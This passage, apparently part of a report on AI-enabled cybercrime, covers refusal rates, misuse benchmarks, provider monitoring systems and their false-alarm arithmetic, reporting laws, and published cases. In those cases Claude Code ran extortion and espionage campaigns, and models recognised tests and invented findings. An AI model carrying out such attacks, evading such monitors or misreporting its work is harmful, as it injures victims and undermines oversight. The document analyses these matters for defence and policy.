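That is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5 per cent matters because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail would be 0.915ⁿ, which drops below one half at the eighth attempt and to about 10 per cent at the twenty-sixth. At the older model's refusal rate, two attempts would give the attacker a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. This explains why no provider relies on refusals alone, but it doesn't predict how often criminals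 succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since the same trick will tend to fail again for the same reason. OpenAI also runs filters and monitors accounts, and someone who makes 26 attempts gives it many chances to notice them.

The refusal rate also depends on which requests the testers chose. OpenAI could raise it by adding clumsy jailbreaks to the set or lower it by removing them. The rate is therefore useful for comparing two models on the same requests, as OpenAI did, but much less useful for estimating how many attackers a model will refuse.

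Some widely used sets of questions can't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 the questions in WMDP, a leading misuse dataset. These are multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity that could be useful to someone planning harm. Both models answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions, although Anthropic had trained them thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests.

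This result mostly reflects the questions rather than a failure of the safeguards. The questions are about subjects close to misuse, but answering them generally does no harm and breaks no provider's rules, so the models had no reason to refuse. A high score shows that a model knows the subject, but not whether its safeguards would stop an attacker, because the test never triggered them.

Such datasets have another weakness. Brown and colleagues found that an internet search or a weak open-weight model is enough for most existing safety tasks. An attacker who can already get the answer for nothing gains little from a better model. They express the gain as a difference:

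uplift = *r*(strong model) − *r*(weak model)

If an attacker using a free model without safeguards can complete 90 per cent of the harmful tasks in an easy test, even a perfect model can add only 10 percentage points. To measure a large uplift, a test has to include tasks that weak models fail.

The researchers built a procedure called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to produce better questions, which weak models got wrong and safety-trained models refused, but which capable models could answer when they didn't refuse. Starting from 4,800 candidates, they ended up with 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3 per cent of the time, because it nearly always refused, while the company's smaller o3-mini was right 77.7 per cent of the time. A safeguard test can therefore be informative, but only about 1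 per cent of the candidate questions were good enough for this one.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, researchers at Cisco, wrote 100 technical questions an attacker might ask. They compared these questions with HarmBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests. They also checked how often the models complied when the malicious purpose of their questions was clear.

| Model | Complied: HarmBench hacking requests | Complied: purpose stated | Complied: ordinary technical question | Correct: ordinary technical question |
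|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

A developer that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on HarmBench would have reported that it refused 92 per cent of requests for help with hacking. But the model answered 93 per cent of the technical questions that someone might really ask during a break-in. System administrators routinely ask such questions, while criminals have little reason to send requests like those in HarmBench. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals can't prevent this sort of misuse.

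### How much help is a half-right answer?

The models in the table answered correctly between a third and just over half of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda graded the answers automatically, by looking for key phrases or running the model's programs in a sealed environment, and repeated the whole test five times. They left out a few parts of an attack, including how the intruder first gets in and moves between machines, because good questions about those parts depend too much on the particular target.

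Based on these results, they judged the danger to be moderate. A chatbot helped attackers learn known methods faster, but its user still had to know what to ask and to notice when the answer was wrong. It didn't let a complete beginner carry out a whole attack or one person attack hundreds of targets, and it didn't make attacks much cheaper. Many kinds of attackers would find it useful, but it only sped up existing techniques. Judged only by the chatbot's rates of compliance and accuracy, the risk might have seemed high.

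Most of these reasons no longer hold after the Zero Energy result. GPT-6.2 Astra did the hacking itself instead of answering a hacker's questions, and nobody had to spot its mistakes. If someone has access to such a model and no safeguards stop them, it matters much less whether they know what to ask. The cost has changed too, and a gang that can pay for one run can pay for many at once. Both of the institute's ranges also test the work after a break-in, the part whose automation Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned about. Their judgement still fits cases like the Dutch furniture fraud, but it is out of date for agents.

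Their advice to researchers has held up better. They wanted academics to work with security companies that see real attacks, and to test tasks that known criminals attempt. They also wanted every score to come with a baseline of what the attacker could do without AI or with tools already on sale. They asked for prices too, citing a METR finding that AI costs about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both can do. The prices for Zero Energy meet part of this request, but we can't tell from them how many criminals would pay $168 when they could buy a stolen password instead.

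### People with and without a model

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same target and amount of time, and let only one group use the model. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, so any large difference in results is probably due to the model.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that some earlier evaluations included trials of this kind, with people attempting capture-the-flag exercises. The main results of 2026 come from The Last Ones, Zero Energy and ExploitBench, in which the models work alone. The AI Security Institute uses human experts mainly to show how long a task should take. This allows a comparison between a model and an expert, but not between beginners with and without the model.

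Trials need a lot of volunteers. Imagine one with 40 people, in which 10 of the 20 with a model break in and only 6 of the 20 without one do. The success rates are 50 and 30 per cent, an apparent uplift of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.15

and the 95 per cent interval is about twice that on either side, so it runs from roughly −10 to +50 points. The model might have made an enormous difference or none. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true uplift of this size, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group. Skilled hackers are expensive, and by the time a team has recruited 180 volunteers and run the trial, the developer may have replaced the model.

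For the strongest agents, a trial with beginners might not add much. Without a model, the beginners would presumably all fail at Zero Energy. With GPT-6.2 Astra and no safeguards, they would succeed about as often as the model does alone, as long as they could start it and state a goal, so the trial would mostly repeat the capability test. Keeping the safeguards on would be more informative, as would recruiting experienced people to see whether the model makes them faster or lets them take on harder targets. Trials could also study frauds in which the model only helps with the wording. If some companies agreed, researchers could send their accounts departments fake invoices in good and bad Dutch and compare how many staff fall for each.

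### Tests that models have outgrown

A capability test can't measure further progress once every strong model passes it. The AI Security Institute estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which the model starts to fail, and by May 2026 the institute was running out of long enough tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once the institute lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. The institute found that without this limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit so that models could be compared, and accepted that the results would understate what they can do.

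The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time it was used. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said nobody had expected this until the following year. A range that models always solve still proves that they can solve problems of that difficulty, but it can't show which of two models is more dangerous or how much the next one has improved.

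Harder tests are expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known benchmark, built on serious flaws that nobody had published. He said that doing this responsibly would mean buying zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

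Outside testers also lack time and access. Some told Axios that they now got days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often had to share one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. A short or capped test can understate a model's ability. On the institute's ranges, models got further the more text they could process, and they were still improving at the highest limit it tried, 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

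Tests can also err in the other direction. Amin Karbasi, an AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark, companies may be training their models on it. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said models are also getting better at recognising tests, so testers have to guess how a model would behave when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Companies let outside testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the firms they examine. Chan said this causes much of the trouble testers have with time and access.

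Testing itself carries risks. In 2026, some test runs affected real people and systems with no malicious user involved. iTnews describes one of these in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### When the tests warned first

Despite these problems, tests in 2026 several times gave warning of a model's abilities before its public release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but restricted access to it after tests showed that it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The institute's later tests supported this decision.

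One company's restriction on Mythos kept this level of hacking ability off the open market for only about three weeks. On 30 April the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that anybody could already use GPT-5.5, which the institute had found comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI had put safeguards on GPT-5.5, so not everyone could use its full hacking ability.

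Open-weight models also limit what restricting a model's release can achieve. In tests during 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and the AI Security Institute later found that the gap had narrowed. It warned that this did not mean open-weight models would soon match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do catch up at roughly the earlier pace, a restriction gives defenders some months to repair their systems.

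OpenAI also changed its plans because of its tests of Astra. Over several weeks in the summer of 2026, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, and to more defenders later. It expected the safeguards to get in the way of some of defenders' legitimate work at launch. When GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, OpenAI again reserved the version with fewer refusals for approved security users.

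The most striking warnings have come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

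In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics. The government wants organisations to adopt those standards quickly, and both companies moved their own adoption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

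The tests gave defenders about as early a warning as possible, because the models were still inside the companies. Defenders could start replacing the weak cryptography before any customer could misuse the models. But the tests could show only that the weaknesses exist and that a model can find them. The weaknesses were there long before the tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so nobody can say how long the defenders' head start will last.

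## How a provider finds misuse and makes it public

Once customers are using a model, its provider can see what they ask it to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators, divides their work into six steps. They detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to establish who is behind it, ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the safeguards, and share their findings. They name a culprit only where the evidence allows it, and share findings only when they consider them relevant.

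### The first signal

No staff could read all of a provider's traffic, so automatic filters screen it first. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's filters have to process trillions of tokens without using too much computing power or disrupting harmless conversations. These filters, called classifiers, are versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular violations, and several can monitor the same conversation. If one detects a possible attempt to write malicious code, Anthropic can add instructions that change how Claude responds or, in a few kinds of cases, stop the response.

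A filter that works during a conversation has to decide quickly and with little information. In a case like the medical supplier's, it might flag nothing until the gang asked for a ransom note.

Unusual volume or pace can also draw attention to an account, and Anthropic looks for sudden spikes above typical use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes thousands of requests, often several per second, at the peak of a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in September 2025. Nobody can type that fast, but many businesses connect their own software to a model and send requests just as quickly, so speed is a reason to examine an account, not proof of misuse.

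Other signals come from outside the company. Anthropic's investigators work with intelligence partners, read security industry reports, and watch social media and hacker forums. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users connected to Russian-speaking criminals whom OpenAI saw posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. It also describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

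A provider may learn of some misuse only through an outside tip. No well-designed filter would flag the furniture fraudster's polite note about an invoice. The provider would have to hear about the theft from the company or the police, who would first have to suspect that the fraudster had used a model for the email.

### Why most flags are wrong

Attackers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to attackers. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. That makes 900 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged account is malicious is

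900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 per cent. If the provider banned every flagged account automatically, it would ban 11 innocent customers for each attacker and still miss 100 attackers.

Catching more attackers would hardly improve this figure. If the filter caught all 1,000, about 9 per cent of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of innocent accounts and still caught 900 attackers, 47 per cent of its flags would be right. However, the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the filter less sensitive, which also makes it catch fewer attackers.

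People also have to check the flagged accounts. At 20 minutes each, 10,899 accounts take about 3,600 hours. If the filter flagged that many every week, the provider would need about 90 full-time reviewers. Only about one account in twelve would be malicious, so the reviewers would have to stay alert while spending most of their time on innocent customers.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of flagged accounts that people have to review. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the malicious accounts that the filter flagged and clears 95 per cent of the innocent ones.

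| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the filter | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| After a second check | 810 | 500 | 62% |

The reviewers now need about 440 hours instead of 3,600, but the provider misses 190 attackers instead of 100. The calculation also assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the filter's mistakes, which it probably would if it only read the same request again. A useful second check needs new information, most obviously from the rest of the account's history.

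### What a series of requests reveals

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of click farms, which cheat advertisers with fake clicks, to explain why Anthropic looks beyond single requests. Someone running a click farm and someone testing a website may send identical requests to click a button, and the difference appears only across many requests.

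OpenAI has the same difficulty with hackers. It reports that a meaningful share of the threat activity it finds consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating text, changing code or building a website, so it looks for patterns of behaviour.

Clues that would not justify a ban individually can together make misuse likely. In the example above, the odds that an account is malicious are about 1 to 10,000 before any investigation. Suppose an investigator then notices something ten times as common among attackers as among innocent users. The odds rise to 1 to 1,000, but the user is still almost certainly innocent. After a second clue of the same strength the odds are 1 to 100, after four they are even, and after five they are 10 to 1 in favour of misuse.

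The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, and often they aren't. A penetration tester scans networks, looks for flaws and tries out passwords, all as part of one legitimate job. An investigator who counts these as three separate clues will be far too confident that the tester is an attacker.

Reading whole histories is slow, so Anthropic has models do much of it, using a method that Sumers and colleagues call hierarchical summarisation. A model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the possible harm and cites interactions as evidence. Staff use the ratings to decide which reports to read, then check the cited interactions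 and a random sample of others.

The method can find problems that its instructions do not specifically cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Human raters judged 96 per cent of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, and 98 per cent complete enough. At that accuracy rate, an account with 200 interactions would have about eight unreliable summaries, so staff have good reason to check the originals. The team also found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable, but said their quality was harder to measure.

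Reviewing conversations together can also correct false alarms. Anthropic's filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons flagged some conversations about the news, which the summarising system correctly identified as harmless when it reviewed several flagged conversations together.

### From a flag to a ban

An investigator who confirms misuse in one account still has to find out whether the same people control others. OpenAI described a group of Korean-language accounts, many of them active during the same narrow periods. Each seemed to have its own technical job. Together, the accounts looked like an organised team, some of whose members were working on malicious software, although an account used to convert browser extensions from Chrome to Safari looks like an ordinary programmer's on its own.

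The language, the working hours and the overlap with a report by the security firm Trellix all fitted what researchers know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently. Anthropic says an operation's sophistication, a traditional clue, no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that recently needed many skilled people.

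A provider can ban people for breaking its rules without knowing who they are. In the September 2025 case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in the middle of the month and spent the next ten days investigating its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

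Banning accounts one at a time may alert the remaining users that someone is watching. Waiting could give investigators a fuller picture, but the attackers would keep stealing. In the case of the medical supplier, waiting another day to identify the whole gang might mean losing the customer records.

Warning the victim may do more good than banning the user. Conversations can contain the names of targets, so a provider may know about a break-in before the victim does. But OpenAI says it could not independently verify what the Russian-language users did outside ChatGPT, so a provider may be able to tell the victim only that someone has been trying to break in.

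The provider then changes its safeguards. After the September case, Anthropic expanded its detection and built better classifiers. Such changes are meant to protect later victims, but every new filter also adds false alarms.

### What false alarms cost

An average false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate among security professionals. Suppose 20,000 of the provider's 10 million accounts belong to them, and half of the 10,000 or so wrongly flagged accounts are theirs. The filter then flags one in four of their accounts, compared with about one in 2,000 of the rest. The provider could still report an overall rate of 0.1 per cent, even though the filter interrupts many people who repair software.

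OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith security work harder. Interruptions are especially serious during an attack, because the defender may need an answer before the intruder reaches the next machine.

False alarms also affect privacy. In the example, staff would look through the conversations of almost 10,000 innocent people to find 900 attackers. People tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers' secrets, and a reviewer who opens an account to check for hacking may see all of this. Sumers and colleagues say that having people read unflagged conversations would raise privacy concerns, and that there are too many to read anyway. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations.

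Keeping conversations longer makes patterns easier to see but means storing more private data. A provider that deletes conversations immediately protects its customers from leaks and from staff reading them, but it has no records to check when a victim reports a break-in.

### Verified access for defenders

Providers have begun checking who their users are and relaxing safeguards for those they trust, so that the safeguards interrupt fewer defenders. OpenAI started its Trusted Access programme in February 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April gave a small group of organisations that protect critical software the time to repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

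Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access.

| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and building attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
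| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their registration details and, for the higher levels, evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

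Verification changes the starting odds in the earlier arithmetic. If attackers are much rarer among verified users than among the public, a suspicious request from a verified user is more likely to be innocent, and the provider can let more such requests through. A criminal could still get into the group, because verification establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. Defense Access is open to people who earn rewards for reporting security flaws, and one extortionist in Anthropic's reports claimed to earn such rewards.

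A verified account would also be valuable to a thief, so Anthropic imposes security rules on account holders. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can no longer use long-lived keys. Participants get fewer interruptions but less privacy, because Anthropic generally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this requirement.

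The programme suits established firms better than people working alone. A freelance penetration tester can apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must have at least two certified testers and have been registered for at least a year.

Providers can also reach defenders through the defenders' existing security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds OpenAI's models into these companies' products. Anthropic lets approved firms offer some defensive products only if customers can't instruct the model directly or see its raw output. The provider then has to vet one security company instead of that company's thousands of customers.

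### Whether the public finds out

The provider usually decides whether to make misuse public. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and that its reports should help other developers recognise similar activity. It also has commercial reasons to publish, since a report can show that its investigators are competent and its model is powerful. But publishing a case may also embarrass the company, expose a victim or show attackers how they were caught.

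Providers publish only some of the misuse cases they find. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported stopping more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some involved in propaganda and fraud as well as hacking. Anthropic publishes only its most notable cases. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, but readers can't work out from that total how many cases it left out, because one attacker can hold many accounts.

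Investigations can delay publication. An early announcement might prompt suspects to destroy evidence, and a victim may need time to get the intruder out. Anthropic published the September 2025 case on 13 November, about two months after the first signal. Its September 2026 report covered activity it had stopped since December 2025, so some cases may have been nine months old when they became public.

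Outsiders also have trouble checking what a provider publishes. The day after announcing the 2025 case, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. In the corrected version, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Only Anthropic had the records needed to check either version.

### What companies have to report

California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law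 firm Wiley.

Providers of general-purpose AI can follow the European Union's code of practice or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission began enforcement in August 2026. The code's section on serious incidents, reproduced on the same site, sets different deadlines for different harms.

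| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
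| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| What the public receives | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No public incident report required |

Ordinary criminal misuse falls far below the two American thresholds. Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". For a cyberattack, this essentially means one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and that the model carried out with "no meaningful human oversight". The laws also cover some other events, such as a model deceiving its own developer or a theft of the model's files that leads to injury, but none of these describes a criminal using a chatbot.

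The theft from the medical supplier fails both parts of the test, because the damage is too small and a gang member makes the important decisions. If the same gang caused $2 billion in damage while directing the agent closely, the attack would probably still fall outside the definition. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover such attacks, since it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. An attack that endangered patients in one hospital might not count as one.

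The European code covers incidents much closer to ordinary crime. It explicitly includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and applies even when the model contributed only indirectly. The provider must report a breach even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to it. The theft of a medical supplier's customer records could well be serious enough to report, though the furniture fraud is a more doubtful case. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, which gives providers some room to decide.

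All these deadlines depend on what the provider knows. Under the European code, the deadline starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider that never connects its model with the furniture fraud has nothing to report, however low the threshold is. The code therefore calls for providers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research, and to make it easier for users and others to report them.

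Even reported incidents may stay secret. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that the versions lawmakers receive may omit trade secrets. The legislature argued that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's list of required agency reports. Given the threshold, it may cover very few cyberattacks.

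The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can fine developers with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's new office may later require more information after an incident. Congress could instead remove the state rules. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would also override state AI laws but would give AI companies a duty of care.

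On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves". Although the companies' promises are voluntary, audits could still be useful here if they covered misuse. An auditor with access to provider records could check how many confirmed cases a company left unpublished and how often it warned the victims. Outsiders can't check either from the company's own reports.

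### What companies tell one another

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. One provider might see a translated email and another might see a question about a stolen database, with neither seeing enough to act.

Providers already exchange some information. OpenAI shared technical indicators with partners after banning the Russian- and Korean-language accounts, and Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate. Providers can also learn from each other's published reports. OpenAI used a 2025 report by Anthropic to link people it had banned the year before to a propaganda operation that Anthropic had stopped.

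Shared information is valuable because it can greatly change the odds that an account belongs to an attacker. For example, another company might report an email address that is 10,000 times as common among attackers' accounts as among innocent ones. That clue alone would raise the odds in the earlier example from 1 to 10,000 to about even, which would otherwise take four weaker clues. Sharing an address also reveals far less private data than sharing whole conversations.

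Companies may hesitate to share even that much if they fear being sued. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some legal protection when they share information about threats, and the federal draft of June 2026 would extend the act through fiscal year 2035. The shared information can still be wrong. If one provider mistakenly lists a penetration tester's email address, others may ban the tester too, and each new ban may seem to confirm the first.

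## Published cases from model providers

In the earliest cases that providers published, from 2024, attackers asked models for translations and help with code, whereas in the latest cases models carried out much of the break-in.

### From translations to ransom notes

In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, announced that it had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate text, find mistakes in code and do simple programming. The Russian group, for example, had asked about satellite communications and radar. Microsoft had found no significant attack that used the models, and OpenAI thought GPT-4 offered hackers little they couldn't already get from non-AI tools.

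Hardly any of those requests would have identified the user as a spy. OpenAI credited information from Microsoft, which already tracked the five groups, so the misuse came to light because of who the users were. Testing GPT-4's answers before release could not have revealed it.

Eighteen months later, the model was doing much more. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have hit 17 or more organisations in about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude looked for weakly protected systems, helped the criminal get in, and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances, proposed ransoms and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally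 higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

In the invented case of the medical supplier, a gang member chose which database to copy. This criminal let Claude make some decisions of that kind, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

Anthropic's investigators found the extortionist by actively searching for suspicious activity, which they call threat hunting. They then began building a filter so that the company's routine checks, which had presumably missed this attack, would catch similar ones. Anthropic later dated the discovery to June, about two months before it published the case.

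Threat hunting also uncovered a Chinese group that had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnam. The group used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in 12 of the 14 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques. It appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic doesn't say how far into the campaign it noticed the misuse.

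In October 2024, a North Korean group created four accounts. Anthropic automatically banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a request. The group had used internet infrastructure that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea, so Anthropic could act on their investigations. The attempted misuse came to light after the model's release but before the group used it, although the public heard about it only ten months later.

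In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking developer was using Claude to write malicious software. Anthropic linked the conversation to copies of the software on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Copies appeared there within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and Britain, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the developer might be using the software on real people. That is plausible, but anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, including the developer.

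In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the attackers in its own cases "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. One case study, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes Russian-speaking criminals who wanted help with programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. Another (OpenAI, 2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to support phishing. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and OpenAI thought they fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence.

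The extortionist in Anthropic's report also followed an old playbook, stealing files and threatening to publish them. The two companies disagree about whether it matters that one person can do this to 17 organisations in a month. "Move faster" describes that case accurately but understates how serious it was. OpenAI was also writing only about its own models and users, so both companies may have been right about what they saw.

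### The espionage campaign of September 2025

A month after OpenAI's verdict, on 13 November, Anthropic announced the case that has caused the most argument. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that it had got into a handful of them. The company calls the group GTG-1002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for attackers it has seen misusing AI.)

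The group had built software that connected several copies of Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the work among the copies. The copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, tried passwords and searched databases for useful intelligence, keeping notes so that the work could resume days later. People decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic saw signs that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

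Anthropic says the sustained activity set off its detection systems only after the campaign was under way. The company took another ten days to work out the campaign's full extent.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. The company bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but doesn't publish the calculation. It does give rough times for two examples, which readers can use to work out how much of that time involved human work.

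| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to break in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

If the operator spends 10 minutes on a task and Claude spends an hour, the operator accounts for about 14 per cent of the total time. So in these two examples people did, if anything, less of the work than the estimate for the whole campaign suggests.

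Time is an odd way to measure how much of the work Claude did. A model that sends several requests per second does far more in an hour than a person does, so the human share would be close to zero if we counted actions instead of minutes. If we counted only the decisions to break in and to take data, it would be close to 100 per cent, because a person approved them. It's also unclear how the estimate treats the time people spent building the software before they entered the first target. The figure of "80 to 90 per cent" is best read as a claim that Claude did most of the hands-on work, not as a measurement.

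Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

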